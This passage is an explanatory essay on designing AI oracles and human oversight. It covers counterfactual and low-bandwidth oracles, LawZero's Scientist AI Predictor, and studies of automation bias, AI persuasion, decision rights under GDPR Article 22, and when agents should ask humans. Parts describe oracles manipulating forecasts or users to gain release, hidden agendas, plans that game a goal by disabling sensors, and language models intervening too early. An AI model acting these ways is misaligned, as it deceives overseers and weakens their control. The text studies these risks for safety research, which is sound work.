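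When the regulator publishes the 8% forecast, customers stay calm and the bank's risk falls to 5%. The forecast is slightly too high but does no harm. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a causal diagram. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on anything that happens in the world where people read its answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

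The forecast can still influence whether the bank fails. Suppose customers are already nervous and the bank would have a 60% chance of failing without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle then gives 60%, the regulator publishes that figure, and the risk rises to 95%. The design removes the oracle's reward for causing a panic, but an answer can still cause one without being selected for that purpose.

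Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the difference between published and erased forecasts with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 25 down to 0. With one, a company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. As the network trained, its error fell to zero in the episodes where the forecast was erased. It didn't in the episodes where the forecast was published, because the network was forecasting what profits would be without a published forecast. The experiment shows that the reward rule teaches the intended answer in a simple case. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether the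 rule would restrain a system that could.

### What the counterfactual oracle costs

Operators can ask a counterfactual oracle only questions whose answers an automatic grader can check, and the grader must be safe from manipulation. They can ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, only if someone will test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. According to *Contest*, an announcement that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, users also can't have long discussions to clarify their terms, and the answer may describe a world different from their own.

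The oracle also learns only from erased episodes. If the machine erases one answer in 100, it takes a million questions to produce 10,000 graded examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasure happens only inside the system's own model of the world, so users never lose a real answer. But the forecast then depends on how well the system models a world without it, and there are no real erasures to test that model against.

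When an erasure happens, the operators have to go without the answer. If they put the same question to another oracle, people read a forecast after all, and the hidden oracle's best answer has to account for that. Rubi and Johannes think operators are likely to ask another oracle, perhaps by rewording the question.

They also show that using several counterfactual oracles can bring back the original problem. Suppose two agencies each run one and both publish forecasts for the bank. Each oracle answers as if its own forecast were hidden, but customers can still read the other agency's. If that other forecast is 95%, customers panic, so the oracle's best answer is also 95%. The same reasoning applies if the other forecast is 5%. Both agencies could therefore publish 5% or both could publish 95%, and the scoring rule again doesn't determine which.

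Rewarding each oracle for predicting a world with no oracles at all would avoid this. But that world might be so different from ours that the answer would be useless, and Rubi and Johannes don't know how anyone could train an oracle to predict it.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". The answer that would persuade someone to release the oracle isn't on the list, so the oracle can't give it, however large the reward would be.

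People read every answer the oracle gives, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. For example, if the question is which of ten companies' shares will do best next week, the reward could be (10 − rank) / 9. The oracle then earns 1 for naming the best performer, 7/9 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

This doesn't help in the bank example. If the list contains 5% and 95%, customers will see whichever forecast the oracle gives, and both remain equally accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Good questions have the same best answer whether or not the oracle replies.

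A short list also limits how much the oracle can convey. If the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, the oracle can distinguish 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but the combined answer can be harmful even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if the operators can verify and reward one half before asking for the other. For a similar reason, each reward must depend on a single answer. An oracle whose reward also depended on later answers could give a series of individually safe replies that are dangerous in combination.

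In return, people can ask for judgments that no automatic grader could make. A funder might ask which of several research projects is the most promising, fund that project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder can judge "better" entirely subjectively. A counterfactual oracle can't easily help with such a question, but it can give answers of any length. The water-main engineer could ask a counterfactual oracle for the probability that each of her 2,000 mains will break, because repair records would later show which ones broke. She would need the short list to choose among eight repair plans by how satisfied she would be with the result.

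### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle has a dangerous goal and try to make sure it gains nothing by pursuing that goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose training a system that has no goal, which they call Scientist AI.

In their plan, a world model generates theories about what causes what, and weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. An inference machine then estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true by averaging over the weighted theories. Suppose two theories about a chemical process fit the data equally well, and one puts the chance of an explosion at 0% while the other puts it at 40%. The inference machine should report 20%. A system that used only one theory might report 0%.

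Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs three things: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI is supposed to have the intelligence, but it can affect the world only by reporting probabilities. They define having a goal as preferring one outcome to another when nothing else favours it. A classifier that learns only from how often things occur has no goal in this sense, but it has a preference if its designers make it count errors about one category double.

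Several features of the design are meant to keep goals from appearing:

- The system trains on a fixed set of data. It can improve its score only by changing its own parameters, so changing anything in the outside world gains it nothing.
- Each question has a single correct probability, given the theories and the data, which leaves no room to pick an answer for its effects. A question with an impossible premise has no such answer, so the system should reject it.
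- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next in which it could store a plan.
- Theories that contain a hidden agenda are longer, and each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.

The question "Will the bank fail?" has no single answer if the forecast itself affects the outcome. Bengio and colleagues recommend adding a condition that removes this effect, as in "Will the bank fail if nobody publishes a forecast?", which does have a single answer. Scientist AI can answer such questions by reasoning about a hypothetical world, so it doesn't need the real erasure event that Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle requires.

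Asking about a hypothetical world doesn't guarantee that the answerer ignores the real one. Rubi and Johannes give the example of someone who, when asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman, gives the answer that will impress his friends. They also point out that historical data contain no cases in which the new oracle's own forecasts changed events. An oracle that exploits its influence could therefore fit the data as well as one that ignores it. The argument from length is meant to show that the exploitative oracle is unlikely, but Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research. They also acknowledge that a real neural network will only approximate the single correct probability, so the guarantee that the oracle has no room for choice is weaker in practice.

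### From the proposal to LawZero's predictor

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the current design. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that the statement is true, in this case 0.05.

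LawZero sorts the training text before the Predictor learns from it. Measurements, proven mathematical results and the output of computer code go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record of what was said, along with who said it, where and when. If a website claims that a pill cures baldness, the Predictor learns as a fact only that the website made the claim, and has to estimate separately whether the pill works. LawZero expects this to prevent the Predictor from picking up flattery and deception from people, because it learns to explain what they write rather than imitate it.

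The other main requirement is "consequence-invariance", which means that the training signal may not depend on what happens as a result of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can still forecast those results if asked. Before the system releases an answer, a separate check estimates the probability that releasing it would cause harm and compares this with the risk of releasing nothing. If the difference is too large, the user gets no prediction. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but the check estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

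This check would catch the case in which the counterfactual oracle fails. If the bank has a 60% chance of failing without a forecast, publishing that figure raises the risk to 95%, and a 35-percentage-point increase would presumably exceed any sensible threshold. But if customers learn that the system withholds forecasts that would start a panic, they may panic when it gives none, which would raise the risk without a forecast above 60%.

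Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to guard other AI systems, including agents, by blocking actions that it judges too risky. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises this use. Its theorems concern filters that try to keep harmful requests from reaching a more powerful AI, and it concludes that Scientist AI, used as such a filter, could not reliably block them all. Bengio and colleagues would require the guard to be at least as capable as the system it guards. The critics ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system, if the trusted one is about as capable and costs about as much to run. One possible answer is that the guard only judges actions, while the agent also carries out the task, so a city could want both, although it would have to pay for both.

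*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, argues mathematically that the Predictor is safe. According to LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), serious harm would require the system to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Since training never pushes it in that direction, such coordination would have to arise by chance, which the paper finds extremely unlikely under its stated conditions. How much this proves depends on whether a real training run meets those conditions, and LawZero accepts that some of the argument's assumptions would benefit from testing.

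LawZero says it is still developing Scientist AI. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, and LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the methods they planned to use for generating theories had worked only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a small neural network to produce. In the short term, they proposed adapting existing language models as guards, but these models learned by imitating people and so lack the full design's main safety feature. The case for Scientist AI is therefore still mostly theoretical, while developers already sell agents.

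### If a person follows the oracle's plans

Suppose the engineer asks an oracle what to do next to keep the city's water running. She does it, reports the result and asks again. She and the oracle now pursue a goal over many steps and change course when circumstances change, so together they count as an agent under the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by writing a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carries out the answers.

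Defenders of oracles can reply that people and their instruments have always formed agents in this sense, and that the danger comes from a system selecting its outputs for their effects. A doctor with a thermometer pursues a goal, but the thermometer doesn't choose its reading to influence her. LawZero makes a related distinction between goals hidden inside a model and goals written in separate code that people can inspect. If the engineer's oracle is like the thermometer, the goal is hers, it appears in her questions, and she can change it.

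This reply works well for forecasts. The oracle might give the regulator a forecast of 8% because that is the risk without publication, or 95% because a panic is easy to predict. It only answers a question in either case, but the difference matters greatly to the bank.

It works less well for plans. When the engineer asks for the plan most likely to reduce the number of reported breaks, she is asking the oracle to select an output for its effects. She wants it to consider the effects of carrying out the plan but not the effects of telling her about it. An oracle could do this perfectly and still recommend switching off the sensors that report the breaks. That answer would be honest, and the plan would achieve the goal as she stated it. Bengio and colleagues also write that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking even without a reward, for example because the search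 finds loopholes in the safety rules.

How the engineer gets her plans therefore matters. She could write ten plans herself and ask the oracle to estimate the results of each, or she could ask it to find the best of a million. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the oracle's estimates have normally distributed random errors. The best-looking of ten plans will seem about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. The best-looking of a million will seem about 4.9 standard deviations better, because a wider search finds more extreme errors. She also knows roughly what her own ten plans involve before she sees their scores.

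If an honest oracle finds a plan, she can check it by asking the oracle how many homes would lose water, whether the plan touches the sensors, and what would happen if she did nothing. An agent with its own aims might slant its answers to serve them, while a system like the Predictor is meant to have no reason to. But she has to think of the right questions, which gets harder as plans become more unusual.

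The engineer also has to be willing to reject the AI's plans. One commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that keeping humans technically in the loop would make much difference, and noted that in high-frequency trading humans are a disadvantage because they react too slowly. If the engineer forwards every plan to the contractors unread, a short program could do her part faster. The AI would still only answer questions, but the program would turn every answer into an action.

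## Does a person advised by AI decide better than either alone?

An engineer who forwards an AI's plans unread adds nothing to them. If she reads them and changes some, she may make them better or worse. Let a be the probability that the AI's answer is right. Suppose the engineer sees each answer before it takes effect, corrects a share h of the wrong ones, and spoils a share f of the right ones by replacing them with something wrong. The pair's accuracy is then

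a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term is the right answers she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong answers she repairs.

For example, an AI classifies 1,000 water mains as sound or failing, and an engineer reviewing its answers corrects half of its errors (h = 0.5) and spoils 5% of its right answers (f = 0.05). If the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes 100 errors. She corrects 50 of them and spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, so the pair scores 90.5%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it makes 10 errors. She corrects 5 and spoils about 50 of the 990 right answers, so the pair scores 94.55%, well below the AI alone. She judges equally well in both cases, but with the better AI she has far fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

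She improves on the AI only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a), the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. That number is 9 for an AI that is 90% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. Her h/f is 10, so she improves the answers of an AI that is less than about 91% accurate and worsens those of a more accurate one. To improve on the 99% accurate AI while still catching half its errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

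The formula doesn't include her accuracy without the AI. She might do worse alone than the AI and still improve its answers if she has information it lacks, such as that a contractor relined a main last month. The values of h and f can also change. As an AI improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers h. She may also trust it more and overrule it less, which lowers both h and f.

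Accuracy also counts all errors equally. With the AI at 99%, the engineer makes about ten new errors for each one she corrects. That could still be worthwhile if each correction prevents a flood and each new error only sends out an inspector unnecessarily. And accuracy applies only where there is a right answer. The city has to decide how to weigh a hospital against an ordinary street, so the AI can't be 99% right about that. The formula also leaves out the engineer's time and whether anyone can explain the decision to the residents.

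### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

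The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. That was 17 points above the AI's own score, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging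 when to trust the AI on it.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and almost none of the earlier studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Those experiments can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether a person using the tool does better than the tool alone. The baseline is also slightly too high, because it is the better of two measured scores, and luck will have raised that score in some experiments. And results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

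The update has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and people checked 30 papers at each stage. It includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

Both analyses suggest that dividing a task may work better than having a person review complete answers. In the 2026 update, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few for a firm result. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over unaided people in the update. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 comparisons exploratory because studies that divide the work or supply explanations may also differ in other ways.

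### Doctors with a chatbot

Some of the best trials are in medicine, and one of them also tested the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

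The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it did much better than they did on these cases. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 could have replaced them in a clinic, because the writer of a case has already chosen which facts to include, while a doctor with a real patient has to find them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised trials of AI advice have used static written cases or structured tasks.

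Doctors can also trust an AI too much. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

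*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower in the second group. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

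Because both groups had ChatGPT, the trial shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. It doesn't show whether they would have done better without advice, and neither outcome measure scores ChatGPT alone. A real assistant would presumably be wrong in fewer than half of cases, although a lower error rate might make physicians less watchful.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a later trial that tested a way to make physicians more selective. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage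 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This suggests that people can catch more errors if something directs their attention to the doubtful cases. But the warning light is also AI advice, so when all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green and the physician may have even less reason to look. Again, the trial compared two groups of advised physicians and had no group of cases decided by the AI alone.

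### An assistant that speaks when it objects

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' decisions, rather than the reverse. Its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red alert for serious ones. The clinician may ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

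In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, which had randomly given half the clinicians a decision-support tool built on GPT-4o. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

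The tool had little effect until Penda got clinicians to act on its alerts. In the first month, treatment errors fell by about 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians left a red alert, which signals a serious concern, unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw the alerts. That share fell to 20% after Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers.

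The physicians on the panel saw only the written record, which AI Consult comments on, so some of the improvement may be better notes rather than better care. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of whether AI advice to clinicians improved patients' outcomes. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with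 a useful benefit or with none, and because so few treatments failed in either group, the trial could easily miss a modest effect.

The tool again improved the notes. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Both groups used GPT-4o, but these clinicians rejected a lot of good advice, while the physicians in Pakistan had accepted too much bad advice.

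Neither Penda study had a group of patients whom the AI treated alone, and it's hard to see how one could have, because in work like this the AI depends on a person for its facts. Michigan Public describes a clinician who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect, but she had heard the murmur herself through a stethoscope.

### Who judges first

At Penda, the clinician reaches a view before the AI comments. Most decision-support tools show their answer first, which can cause anchoring, where the first figure or diagnosis someone sees pulls their own judgment toward it. Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't require trust in machines. A colleague's guess can have the same effect, and someone who carefully makes her own estimate may still end up too close to the first number she saw. With automation bias, the person may simply accept the answer and stop looking.

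*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the combined effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed that the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

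The experiment measured accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, so it provides values for f and h. In the table below, the second column is 1 − f, the third is h, and the last is the formula's result when 70% of suggestions are right, as they were in the experiment.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
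| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions they received, and only slightly. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected. These figures show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. They do not show how any actual product performs, or how the same radiologists would have graded the mammograms without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

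If a person judges before seeing the AI's answer, agreement between them is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 74% of cases, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. In the other 26%, the AI is right about 69% of the time. Following the AI whenever they disagree gives 90% accuracy overall, the same as the AI alone. But if a colleague who is independently right 85% of the time reviews only the disagreements and settles them, overall accuracy rises to 94%.

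If the person sees the AI's answer first and adopts it, the two agree on every case and are wrong on one in ten, with no disagreements to show which cases to send to the colleague.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice takes the person's time on every case, which sparse intervention is largely meant to avoid. It also gives her a position to defend. Penda originally planned to run its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field in the record, after she has formed a view but usually before she has told anyone.

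Advice that comes first doesn't always have a measurable effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot whose report doctors received before the consultation. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had received a report from those of doctors who hadn't. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The doctors may have reasoned independently, or the reports may have agreed with what they would have written anyway. PreA, AI Consult and the mammogram experiment differ in much more than who judges first, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the order.

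### Advice that comes too early

A person can judge first only if the adviser waits, and language models tend not to wait. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a test for *AI Assistants Overassist* in which one model plays a student who solves a problem step by step and another plays a teacher. The teacher sees the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each piece it can wait or use its one chance to step in. The student was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The problems covered mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers.

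The teachers intervened on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems the student would have solved without help. About a quarter of all interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the opposite. The advice helped on balance, but it didn't make the student reliably better at related new problems.

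When the teacher models could see the whole solution and whether it was right, they intervened on only 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. They also almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one. So the models can hold back when they have enough information to tell that nothing is wrong, but with partial information they intervene as if doing so had no downside.

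Teo and colleagues also had 50 people play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Given the same partial view of the reasoning, people intervened on 74% of problems and the models on 94%. People waited until they had seen about three-quarters of the reasoning, while the models intervened after about one-quarter. The models gave away the full solution in 14% of their interventions, compared with 5% for people. The comparison is small, and the student was simulated. A simulated student can't get bored, lose confidence or learn to wait for the answer, so the effect on real learners is still unknown.

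The timing of an AI's advice matters even when the advice is good. If an engineer has read two of ten pipe records when the AI recommends which main to replace, she reads the other eight with its answer in mind. She may still disagree, but if she agrees, her agreement is no longer an independent check on the AI's recommendation.

### Advice that persuades

An AI adviser can also argue for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance, and they could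 win up to £1,000. The AI shifted people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at telling when a persuader was making things up.

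In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The effects on attitudes mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not help someone who signs a contract on the afternoon of the conversation.

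Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade participants, who weren't responsible for any policy. An engineer who knows her pipes and asks for a neutral assessment is in a different position. But an AI can make a long, fluent case for a wrong answer without being told to persuade, and the experiments give little reason to expect a reader to notice which of 37 claims is false. Persuading her may not require much information about her either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which factual richness mattered more than personalisation, although results on personalisation conflict.

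A more persuasive AI moves the pair's accuracy closer to its own, which improves the result if the engineer's overrides were doing more harm than good. Suppose the AI argues so well that she overrules it 40% as often as before, whether it is right or wrong. Then h falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and f from 0.05 to 0.02. If the AI alone is 90% accurate, the pair's accuracy falls from 90.5% to 90.2%, but if the AI is 99% accurate, it rises from 94.55% to about 97.2%.

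The same pull removes her as a safeguard. If the AI has picked up a preference for cheap contracts, its arguments will push her decision the same way, and she will think the judgment is her own. The experiment with the limited AI suggests a modest precaution: an adviser could give a short answer first and further arguments only on request. No one has tested whether this would help people who make real decisions.

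### When advice is in effect the decision

If the engineer always accepts the AI's answer, h and f are both zero and the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI. She never uses her formal power to decide, but she may still take the blame. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs responsibility for a system she barely controls, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

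Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even when a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

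SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but wouldn't disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court also pointed out that, under SCHUFA's reading, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't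 decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, a score can count as a decision even when a person makes the final choice, if that person draws strongly on it. This resembles the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, under which someone steers a decision only if she would decide differently when the consequences changed. A loan officer who refuses every applicant below a certain score doesn't meet that test, even if the bank's rules call him the decision-maker. But a bank that weighs the score against the applicant's accounts and a conversation with her may not be drawing strongly on it. The Court set no percentage at which advice becomes a decision.

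In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that a person affected by such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the Council must agree before such a proposal becomes law.

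The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that allow most automated decisions if there are safeguards. The rules keep tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

How often a person overrules the system is a poor measure of meaningful involvement. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in 1% of cases. Someone who overruled 1% of cases at random would have the same rate, but would mostly be rejecting correct answers. A bank could test whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors by inserting known errors into the recommendations, as Qazi and colleagues did with the physicians.

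## When should the system stop and ask?

Asking a person is worthwhile only if they are less likely than the system to be wrong, and by enough to justify the time they spend answering.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent is about to act. If it acts alone, it errs with probability p, and an error causes a loss of L. If it asks, the person errs with probability r, and the question costs c, which covers her time and any delay. The average cost is pL for acting alone and rL + c for asking, so the agent should ask when

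(p − r)L > c

For example, let p = 2%, r = 0.5% and c = 30 euros. Asking then lowers the chance of an error by 1.5 percentage points. If a wrong payment would lose the city 10,000 euros, that reduction is worth 150 euros and the agent should ask. If it would lose 500 euros, the reduction is worth 7.50 euros and the agent should pay without asking. The two options cost the same when a wrong payment would lose 2,000 euros.

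When the person reviews an answer that the system proposes, r = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f, where h is the share of wrong answers she corrects and f is the share of right answers she spoils. With the engineer's earlier values of 50% and 5%, r is 5.9% here, almost three times the agent's own error rate, so the agent should never ask her to review such a payment, however large it is. She could get r down to 0.5% by catching 80% of the errors and spoiling only one right answer in 1,000. This comparison doesn't apply when the agent asks what she wants, such as how much the hospital matters. She may misread the question or change her mind later, but the agent has no better authority to consult.

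The idea of weighing a question like any other costly action is older than language models. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that software should use decision theory to choose when to act and when to involve its user, as Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) recount in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*

### Four ways to place an intervention point

The simplest method is a fixed gate, where the designer lists in advance the actions that must wait for a person. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing these gates into a specification of the whole application, alongside its agents, tools and data sources. Separate software enforces the specification while the agents run, so the gates don't rely on the agents to stop themselves.

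Risk and reversibility are sensible criteria for choosing the gates because both affect L. If the city can cancel a mistaken 10,000-euro order for 200 euros, the loss is 200 euros, provided somebody notices in time. The city can't, however, take back an email that reveals residents' addresses.

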